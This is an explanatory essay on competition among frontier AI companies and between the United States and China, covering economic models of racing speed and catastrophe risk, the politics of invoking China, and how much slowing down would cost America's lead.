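In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead models companies as choosing their speed. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

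Each company divides its compute among customers, safety research and the capability research that produces stronger models. Safety research always gets 5 percent. The company picks a share x for capability research and keeps it for the whole period, and customers get the rest. Every company's compute doubles every six months, whatever x it picks.

Progress depends on the square root of the compute in capability research, so a company needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. AI also helps with the work, so the same compute produces ten times as much progress at the end of the period as at the beginning. With Gan's numbers, the length of the takeoff period in months is

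$$T(x)=12\,\log_2\!\left(1+1.83\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}\right)$$

A company that puts half its compute into capability research finishes in 18 months, and one that puts in a quarter finishes in 22. With the same total compute, the second company works about 30 percent more slowly, which by itself would stretch the 18 months to about 25. The delay is shorter because its compute has grown further by the time it reaches each later stage.

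Danger comes from using a capable model, which adds risk every month, and from training a stronger one, which adds risk with each step forward. Safety knowledge reduces both. The hazard, or rate of danger at a given moment, is

$$\lambda=\left(h+k\,\dot F\right)e^{-S}$$

Here h is the danger of using a model at the current capability, k is the danger of each step, Ḟ is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research cuts the danger of every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of 1.39.

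With a month's delay, the companies reach each stage with more safety knowledge but spend longer using dangerous models. When half of all compute goes to capability research, the added knowledge lowers H by 0.108 and the longer exposure raises it by 0.026. Gan calls the net reduction, 0.0825 or about 8.3 percent, the value of a month, written V. This reduction would lower a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to about 73 percent.

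### When a company would accept a month's delay

A catastrophe at any company destroys all of them. If no catastrophe happens, each company has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π for leading the market. A head start improves a company's chance of winning the prize. Each month ahead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, with κ set at 0.075. A company one year ahead of two level rivals would have a 55 percent chance, compared with a third if all three were level. Companies discount future payoffs at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month.

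Suppose that a common rule delays all N companies by a month. None of them gains on the others, so their chances of the prize stay the same. They lose r by waiting and gain V in safety. The delay is worth it to them when

$$V\ge r$$

Now suppose that one company delays alone. It still loses r by waiting. It also loses some of its chance of the prize, which lowers the value of its expected stake by κ(N−1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value. Its own work causes only one Nth of the danger, so its delay makes everyone safer by only V/N. The company accepts the delay when

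$$\frac{V}{N}\ge r+\frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}, \quad\text{or}\quad V\ge Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

With three companies and π at 0.5, the right-hand side is

$$3\times0.25\%+0.075\times2\times0.5=0.75\%+7.5\%=8.25\%$$

A racing company will therefore delay by a month only if the delay reduces the hazard 33 times as much as it would need to for a common rule to be justified. Of the 8.25 percent reduction that the company requires, 0.25 comes from impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other two companies, and 7.5 from competing for the prize.

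In Gan's main case, V rises as companies speed up. Racing companies keep adding capability research until V reaches 8.25 percent, while a common rule would slow them until V fell to 0.25 percent.

### What the race costs

| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
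| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Even a share of 0.06 percent eventually amounts to a lot of compute, because total compute doubles every six months and so grows almost 2,900-fold in 69 months. By the end, capability research has more than three times the compute that a racing company gives it at the start. This assumes that investors keep doubling their spending on computing power for nearly six years while almost none of it goes toward better models. The limit of 12 months is more realistic for a country with a foreign rival. It still cuts the danger by 28 percentage points, but leaves it close to one half.

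The companies themselves would benefit from the rule. By Gan's payoff formula, each company's expected stake is about 3.3 times as large under the common rule as in the race, because survival is worth much more to the company than earlier profits. Executives who ask for regulation could therefore be acting out of self-interest. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the University of Chicago's account of a related model.

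### Why more companies race harder

In Gan's model, each new company gives the others one more rival to beat and leaves each responsible for a smaller part of the danger. The value of a month at which a company accepts delay rises from 5.0 percent with two companies to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Taken literally, the model implies that Google's return to the frontier in October 2026 raised the danger from 53 percent to 75 percent.

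The direction of that change is more believable than its size. V changes slowly over a wide range of speeds, so a modest change in incentives greatly changes how fast the companies go. If a head start mattered half as much, three racing companies would put 8 percent of their compute into capability research instead of 50, and the danger would be 49 percent. Gan also assumes that more companies divide the same total danger among them. If each new company adds its own danger instead, the existing companies don't necessarily race harder, but the total danger still rises with each company added, up to five, the most Gan tried.

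*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In its model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. In Gan's model, each company keeps its own compute when another joins, so the two results don't depend on the same assumption.

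Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of companies above which all of them race, even though they expect the AI to do them more harm than good. A company that quits would still suffer if another company caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Giving each company more resources makes the outcome safer if the number of companies is below this threshold and more dangerous if it is above. The AI arrives sooner in both cases. Restricting every company's compute could therefore backfire if there are only a few companies, because they would have fewer resources for safety.

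### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Racing raises the danger from 6 to 75 percent. Gan attributes 39, 65 or 91 percent of this 69-point increase to the contest for the prize, depending on the method.

The first figure comes from removing the contest while each company still counts only a third of the danger it causes. The danger then falls from 75 to 12 percent, and this drop of 63 points is 91 percent of the 69 points.

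The second figure comes from first making each company count all the danger its own work causes. This lowers the danger from 75 to 33 percent while the contest continues. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, a drop of 27 points, or 39 percent of the 69-point gap. The average of the two figures is 65 percent.

The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, so neither has a single true percentage share. A company that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as much safety to make up for any loss, including the loss of its chance of the prize. This triples the pressure from the contest, from 2.5 to 7.5 percent a month.

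The danger that remains after each change is more useful for policy than the percentages. Making companies bear the full cost of their own risks, as supporters of liability and compulsory insurance want, would cut the danger by more than half even if the contest continued. However, a company can't pay for damage beyond its means. Removing the contest would cut the danger further, but a government can't easily stop customers from preferring whichever company is ahead.

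### If every company published everything

Suppose instead that companies had to publish every discovery about capabilities immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would end. The other problem would end too, because each company would weigh benefits and dangers in the same proportion as the whole industry. With three companies, extra research by one would add a third as much to everyone's speed, and a third as much danger, as the same increase by all three. Each company would therefore accept delay whenever V is at least r, as it would under a common rule.

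In practice, publication would be slower and less complete than this. A company that published three months late would keep a three-month head start, and any research it kept private would revive the race. Publication would also give Chinese developers every discovery, an effect Gan's model leaves out. American companies would then have no reason to race one another, but they would also have no lead over China that would allow them to slow down.

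### If one company slows down alone

If only one of Gan's three companies slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The danger falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The first company would also want to speed up again, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly wouldn't last.

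Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, according to the University of Chicago account. If one company convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, a company whose rival slows down is more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, but it also has a new opportunity to secure its lead. With two companies, the first effect is stronger and the rival slows too. With three, a small slowdown by one company makes the others slow only if the prize is worth more than three times the business that each company keeps anyway. Gan sets the prize at exactly three times that business, so neither result is much help in predicting how Google would respond to a pause at OpenAI.

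In Gan's model, when every company must give 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5 percent, the companies race faster, so the danger falls only from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce the danger to 4 percent.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the assumed 75 percent, the 18 months and the three companies from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and expresses high uncertainty. If the danger at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 4 percent, and the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65 to 44 percent.

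The estimate of how much delay helps comes from the same example. The AI Futures Project supposed that strict government limits on risk could reduce the danger from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how fast safety research lowers the danger. If a year's pause left the danger above about 49 percent, the model could no longer explain why companies race at the assumed speed. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

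Gan also assumes the racing speed, setting it at 50 percent of compute and then choosing κ so that companies in the model race at that speed. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if companies race that fast while knowing how dangerous it is, but it can't prove that competition makes them race.

The companies may not believe that full speed is so dangerous. If they think the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and disregard for the harm to others are enough to explain the assumed speed, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys didn't ask about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous than the average future. But if executives privately hold similar views, persuading them of the danger could slow them more than ending the contest would.

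Gan also leaves out the money companies earn from customers during the takeoff period. Slower research would free compute to serve more customers, so a slowdown would cost companies less than the model implies. But customers pay more for better models, so a company that slowed alone would lose income long before anyone won the final prize. Including this income could therefore change the results in either direction.

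The model does not include a foreign rival, and Gan treats competition between countries in a separate paper. A common rule that adds 51 months would give China more than four years to catch up. The 69 months is therefore the pace that American companies would prefer if they had no foreign competitors, and a poor guide to what Congress could safely require.

The paper is an unrefereed preprint, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code. The takeoff lengths in the table follow from the formula above, and the two conditions are easy to check by hand. The assumptions are a much larger source of doubt than possible errors in the algebra or code.

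### Companies that can watch one another

In Gan's model, companies choose a speed at the start and can't respond when a rival speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1. Safety research moves a threshold forward at a slower, steady speed g. A disaster that ends both companies' profits is possible only after at least one company passes the threshold. A company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

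The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure this with the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of danger at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual, changing danger.

| Effective hazard | What the companies can do |
|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Race; staying together at the safe pace doesn't last |
| Between the two limits | Race, or stay at the safe pace |
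| Above (1−g)α | Stay at the safe pace; always racing doesn't last |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth each company gets when both race instead of keeping to the safe pace. If the danger is smaller than that, slowing down isn't worth it even if both companies do it. The upper limit is the profit growth a company gives up by slowing down alone. If the danger is greater, the leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

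Between the limits, the same danger can lead the two companies to race or not, depending on what each expects the other to do. They can keep to the safe pace if each threatens to race as soon as the other does. Voluntary pacing could therefore last without a law, contrary to Gan's conclusion, as long as each company can see what the other is doing.

Secrecy weakens that threat. If a company can hide its latest models for a time L, it can race unseen and build a lead of (1−g)L before its rival responds. With g at one half, two months of secrecy would yield a lead equal to one month of full-speed progress. When the danger is between the limits, the companies can sustain pacing only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten L, which supports the first step of Amodei's plan. Evaluators wouldn't help if both companies thought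 the danger was below the lower limit, because they would prefer to race anyway.

Knowing about rivals makes a race safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but usually makes it more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Teams in the latter act only once, so a team that learns it has a close rival can't use that knowledge to hold the rival to a bargain. Today's AI companies release models often and can change their plans, so their situation is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company about to build a decisive AI would be in something more like a single final round, where knowing about rivals might make the race more dangerous.

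Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, the delay before anyone notices a breach matters even more. Congress could require evaluators at every American company, but evaluators at DeepSeek would need the Chinese government's consent. Without evaluators, a Chinese company could race undetected for longer than an American one, and the threat of a response would restrain it less.

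## What Washington and Beijing are competing for, and who invokes the race

The American government says it is racing China for global dominance in AI, while China's published plans focus on using AI throughout the economy. Some researchers conclude that the national race is largely a story American companies tell to win money and avoid regulation. The companies would almost certainly race each other even without China. But officials' fear of China also affects policy, and in September 2026 President Trump and his Treasury secretary both cited China as a reason not to slow down.

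### America's stated aims

Trump opened the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) by calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The rest of the plan focuses less on dominance. The White House wants America to have the world's most powerful AI systems, but adds that growth and jobs come from using technology, so the plan promotes adoption at home and exports of American models and chips to allies. It also recommends research on how to control AI systems.

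In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, saying that America would win if 80 percent of the world used its technology. By that definition, the United States could win with slightly worse models than China's, or lose with better ones that few countries bought.

Others mean a race to **artificial general intelligence** (AGI), AI that can do essentially any intellectual task a person can, or to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven ...", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. By autumn 2026 the administration's tone had changed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited Anthropic's Mythos to Congress as a step toward AGI, Revell (2026) reported in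 *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. The administration now preferred the term "superintelligence" for advanced AI.

Bessent, who manages the relationship with China on AI, in June called a Chinese lead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. On September 8 he said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He also ruled out a pause because "China won't pause", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

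These warnings seem to have had a domestic purpose too. The Straits Times took them as an answer to Americans who oppose data centers near their homes, and Trump had warned in late August that such opposition could give China the upper hand. A week later Bessent was more moderate. He told a House committee that the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate" and had spent six months on a framework to combine innovation with safeguards, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. This position leaves room for some caution, since the optimal rate may not be the fastest. Trump left less room for it when he said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

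### China's stated aims

China's most comprehensive AI strategy is the AI Plus initiative, a program to put AI to work in as many industries as possible. Transformer reports that the plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI but says only that the country will explore its "development paths". The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses rather than a machine that equals a human mind. China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

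In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan, a fellow there, describes the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He means they take AI very seriously but mainly want it in factories, hospitals, drug research and government offices. Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's Action Plan, sees a similar strategy in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*. He says China concentrates on robots and other machines that use AI, follows close behind American models with open ones of its own, and adapts today's models to businesses. The first two parts complement each other, because a manufacturer that can't train a leading model can put a cheap open one into its machines.

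China also wants military strength and independence from foreign suppliers. Kahl and Mitre think China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry gives it an advantage in turning commercial technology into weapons. American chip restrictions have given Beijing another reason to build its own supply chain.

A public plan wouldn't reveal a secret project to build superintelligence, so the missing word is only weak evidence that China has no such project. How China uses its chips is better evidence. Transformer finds no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralize computing power, which a serious state project would require. China has too few advanced chips to supply such a project without taking them from companies that now compete for them.

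Chinese state media dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as containment. According to NDTV Profit, Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, has said that China is committed to AI leadership because it "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". Gao doesn't speak for the government, and he was answering American talk of dominance rather than proposals to slow down. But if China fears American supremacy, it might race to prevent it, even without wanting superintelligence for itself.

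### The case that a lead would be decisive

A country might have to race even against a rival with modest aims if the first to build superintelligence could overpower everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024).

He expects AI systems to take over AI research and soon do the work of billions of scientists and engineers. Some of that work would go into weapons and might produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. To show how much a technological lead matters, he cites the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had prepared its defenses, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

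Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. At a rate of a century of progress per decade, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's advantage, while the seven months by which American models have led Chinese ones on average would be worth only about six years of military progress. But he adds that a lead of months might be enough if AI improved very quickly, because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superior ones.

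He thinks nuclear weapons would not protect the weaker side. Better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and improved defenses could stop the missiles that remained.

He also believes that China could catch up if its leaders began to take AGI seriously. It could build power plants faster than America and steal American companies' methods, or it could steal a finished model. Vice President Vance has expressed a related fear, that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

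Aschenbrenner wants America to have a large lead partly so that its developers can pause instead of hurrying through every stage of development. A two-year lead would let them delay for six months at a dangerous moment, but he thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. He considers a treaty fanciful because each side would have too much to gain by breaking it.

### Doubts about a decisive lead

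A common reply is that this race has no finish line. Although he worked on a plan called "Winning the Race", Ball argues that nobody knows where AI development is heading. He compares the two countries to ships sailing toward an unknown destination, but accepts that arriving first is probably better. Arbel and Tokson point out that nobody wins an arms race permanently without conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do the research, or threatening it with annihilation.

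Aschenbrenner could agree with that, since he believes superintelligence would make all of these possible. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would. Many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, so hackers would struggle to disable them. This is a good answer to his argument about hacking, but it doesn't address drones that destroy launchers or sensors that find submarines. Arbel and Tokson also warn that a country which expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might strike first while it still could. If so, an attempt to gain a decisive lead could start a nuclear war before the leading country could win it.

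Rapid copying also makes a lasting lead less likely, but copying still takes months. DeepSeek took four months to follow OpenAI's o1, which would be too slow if the leader could win a war in three. Arbel and Tokson also concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these technologies depend on factories and practical experience. They think AI is easier to copy, but AI also needs those chips.

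AI's military value also depends on adoption. Kahl and Mitre see five races with China: to invent, to use AI in national security, to use it across the economy, to supply the world's technology, and to avoid a collapse in safety standards. They think the United States may be slightly ahead in the first but is weaker in the rest. American security agencies don't get early access to the newest models, and they buy technology slowly.

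The Gulf War supports their point. The coalition's guided weapons were decisive because its forces had already bought them and trained with them. A superintelligence in a company's data center would give the Pentagon a lot of designs, but someone would still have to build and deploy the weapons. Aschenbrenner expects automated factories to shorten the time this takes, but those factories would have to be built first.

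A seven-month lead could decide a war only if both AI research and weapons production accelerated enormously within those months. No country has come close to that. But governments can't rule it out, and even a small chance of total defeat might persuade them to race.

### The claim that the race with China is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them American. He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that people tell the strong version of the US-China race story almost exclusively in the West. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his complaint that many who tell it stand to gain from investment or looser regulation. He doesn't dismiss Aschenbrenner's scenario, since he finds it plausible that a lead in AI could at some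 point become permanent, but he fears that belief in a race will make developers cut corners to be first.

Chan agrees with him about the companies. In the Brookings discussion, Chan attributes the spending on American data centers, perhaps a trillion dollars or more in 2027, to the American laboratories' race to reach AGI first. R. David Edelman, an Obama administration official who took part in the same discussion, thinks American leaders mostly use the race to justify policies after the fact. But he thinks the idea of a race is more deeply built into politics and economics in China than in America.

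### How companies have used China

A Transformer article describes in detail who has used the argument and for what purpose. It is based on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor helped write, so it isn't independent support for his view. But most of its examples are public, so anyone can check them.

| Year | Who invoked China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to intelligence officials | Billions of dollars in government funding |
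| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, to the Senate | No restrictions on innovations such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests |
| 2025 | OpenAI, in comments on the Action Plan | Faster data-center construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta | No patchwork of state AI laws |
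| 2025 | Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman | Election of candidates who favor the industry |

In 2017 Altman told officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One of them later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 comments mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every proposal. The administration later published an AI Action Plan that the industry liked, and the next day the White House compiled the praise in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025).

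Politicians have used the argument too. In 2025, Congress considered but did not pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to beat China by innovating faster, without what he called European-style regulation.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it assumes that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation greatly slows development, and that the speed does more for national security than safeguards would. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. His case against the second is the least certain, because much of the research on how regulation affects innovation concerns environmental rules, and AI laboratories may respond differently from car factories.

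Companies also invoke China on both sides of the dispute over chip sales. Amodei argues that America must restrict sales to stay ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, replies that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company that holds it. Lobbyists can use the China argument to support either policy whatever China is doing, so the argument's popularity is weak evidence about China. It could still be true, since companies have no reason to avoid a true argument that helps them.

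### Evidence that the threat is more than a story

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. They have less money to pursue it than their American rivals. Transformer estimates that Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese executives may also mean something different by AGI, since several prominent Chinese scientists believe it would need a body that can act in the physical world. But a company can be a serious rival without equal funding, as Moonshot showed in 2026 when its Kimi K3 matched Google's best public model.

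The Chinese government has also shown more interest than the fiction thesis suggests. Amadori and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Ó hÉigeartaigh, cite a commitment of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) to AI and robotics, and reports that China warned its AI leaders not to travel to the United States, where they might be pressed for secrets or detained. Both suggest that Beijing considers AI strategically important, though it could do so without aiming for superintelligence.

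American officials seem to have believed in the threat as well. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with President Biden's senior advisers had come back to China, and that the advisers had calculated every move to keep China from winning. The advisers said this in private, where they had less need for a public excuse. Their belief could still have come partly from the industry. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the government commission that warned in 2021 of China's progress in AI, and Transformer describes the commission as full of industry insiders.

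Export controls are the best evidence that Washington's fear is at least partly sincere, and not just a pretext for helping the technology industry. The Biden administration imposed them in October 2022, although they cost American chipmakers sales. Nvidia has called them misguided, and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed making them stricter. Anthropic favors the controls, however, so the industry is not united against them.

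The fiction thesis makes two claims. The first, that China's government isn't racing to build AGI, fits its public plans and its use of chips. The second, that competition with China therefore doesn't drive American decisions, doesn't follow, because an official who wrongly believes that China is racing will hurry just as much as one who is right.

Such a belief can also be self-fulfilling. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's talk of global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Ball thinks the world would become much more dangerous if China adopted the American view of AGI, so he considers it unhelpful for prominent Americans to announce that they will use AGI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

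### Whether the companies would race without China

The timing of events suggests that AI companies would race each other even without competition from China. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google looked far behind. A year and a half later, it was putting up what Aschenbrenner calls "a very serious fight". Google was chasing OpenAI, and China was not a plausible reason for its effort, because no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024. Anthropic had also joined the race by then. Its founders had left OpenAI alarmed by its pace, but they went on to build competing models.

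The money is mostly private too. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Goldman Sachs projects that five American technology companies will spend $764 billion in 2026, more than 400 times the Pentagon's 2024 request. The comparison is rough, since the years differ, other agencies also buy AI, and the companies also use their data centers for other work. But public money would still be a small part of the total after correcting for these differences. Edelman traces most of the private money to established technology companies' profits. Google would have reason to defend its profits against OpenAI even if every Chinese developer closed.

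The companies might race more slowly without China. Fear of China has helped them get faster permits for data centers and lighter regulation, and it has probably attracted some investors. Aschenbrenner started a fund soon after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centers. That is small compared with what the technology companies spend themselves.

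### Whether Washington would want speed without the companies' rivalry

Governments have raced before without competing companies to push them. The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared Germany would do so first. It continued the project after Germany surrendered, which Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* notes was well before America used the bomb.

The national race has causes of its own. Washington began to worry about Chinese competition in AI before the current company race took shape. In 2017 China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American defense officials took notice. Washington's export controls came a month before ChatGPT's release.

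But the United States can compete with China without hurrying American companies. President Biden tried to slow China down while requiring American developers to report basic safety information. Trump revoked that requirement on his first day in office. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, so the model can hardly have caused the decision. Sacks later cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right, which is a clear example of what Edelman means by justifying a policy after the fact.

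The two presidents faced the same rival but chose opposite policies on safety rules, so something other than China must explain the difference. Industry influence is one likely explanation. Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, Sacks had invested in several AI companies, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. These connections don't prove that the companies caused the change, since Trump may have preferred less regulation anyway.

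The events of September 2026 are harder to explain by lobbying. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers, had publicly supported a joint slowdown, but the administration refused and pushed for speed. Bessent told Congress that large laboratories must not capture their regulators, "because that will stop innovation", and he recommended more open-source models as part of the response to China. Other businesses still stood to gain from faster development, including Nvidia, which sells more chips when more companies build data centers.

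If the American companies stopped competing with one another, Washington would probably still want them to stay ahead of China. It would have to persuade investors to keep spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on that goal, or provide the money itself.

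## Whether the United States would lose its lead by slowing down

Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. If American companies stopped improving their models, China would probably need nine months to a year to catch up, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models that they would slow down too. The United States could therefore slow down for more than seven months without losing its lead, but not for several years, and some ways of slowing down could increase the danger to the world.

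### The lead as a limit

Amodei wants a slowdown, but in a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that pacing will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If democracies slow down by more than that lead, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead.

The simplest way to calculate the limit is to assume that China keeps its present speed. If China is L months behind and American companies slow to a fraction v of their usual speed, China draws level after

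$$t=\frac{L}{1-v}\ \text{months}$$

If their lead is seven months, the American companies could stop completely for seven months, work at half speed for 14, or work at three-quarters speed for 28 before losing it. In each case they would give up seven months of progress.

But China might slow down too. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies so closely. A developer that depends on new American models for much of its progress will slow down when American companies stop releasing them.

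Recent delays in China support this. Z.ai (Zhipu) missed its November 2026 target for releasing GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, an anonymous source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defenses against distillation. The same defenses reportedly slowed Moonshot. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects such defenses to affect mainly post-training and the smaller releases between flagships. The large pre-training runs behind flagship models depend more on chips. An American slowdown would probably also hurt Chinese developers' post-training before their pre-training.

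But this evidence concerns blocked access. If American companies merely slowed down, Chinese developers could keep copying existing models until they matched them.

### Limits on compute or on AI-run research

In a December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government restricts what companies use to build models, by limiting either their compute or their use of AI to do AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would then lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it.

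Because capability rises with each doubling of compute, a company that gives up half its compute loses much less than half its progress. The think tank IFP treats a doubling as equivalent to 3.25 months of progress, so halving compute would set the company back by roughly that much. The table uses IFP's figure of a 16-fold American advantage in compute and assumes that distillation halves the resulting 13-month lead and that China keeps all its compute.

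| Research compute that American companies keep | Advantage over China | Lead if distillation always recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation always recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16-fold | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8-fold | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4-fold | None | 3.3 months |
| A tenth | 1.6-fold | None | 1.1 months |

The last column is more plausible, because Chinese developers can't copy advances that nobody has made. On those figures, ChinaTalk's conclusion holds for moderate limits, but the strictest proposals would use up most of the lead. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for building stronger models. A company that now spends half its compute on building stronger models would have to cut that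 share by at least 90 percent.

The weakest part of this estimate is the length of lead it assigns to each doubling of compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, while IFP's rule gives 11 months. If the higher figure is right, America's chips give it a longer lead than IFP thinks, but each cut in compute would also shorten that lead by more. The losses would take time to appear, since a company with half its usual compute falls behind gradually.

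Limits on AI-run research are harder to assess, because nobody knows how much AI already speeds up the work. If it helps little, such a limit would do little to set back the United States or slow China, but if it helps a lot, the length of the limit matters a great deal. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that companies should be allowed to do research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If China is really about nine months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, American researchers would then work with AI no better than China's best.

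Chinese researchers might have better AI help than American ones, since they could use the newest American models through resellers. Alibaba has already used Claude to help build its training systems. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would avoid most of this problem.

### Longer delays before release

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep building models but test each one for longer before releasing it. They lose sales during the delay, though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would necessarily get that business. The delay also leaves Chinese developers without recent models to distill.

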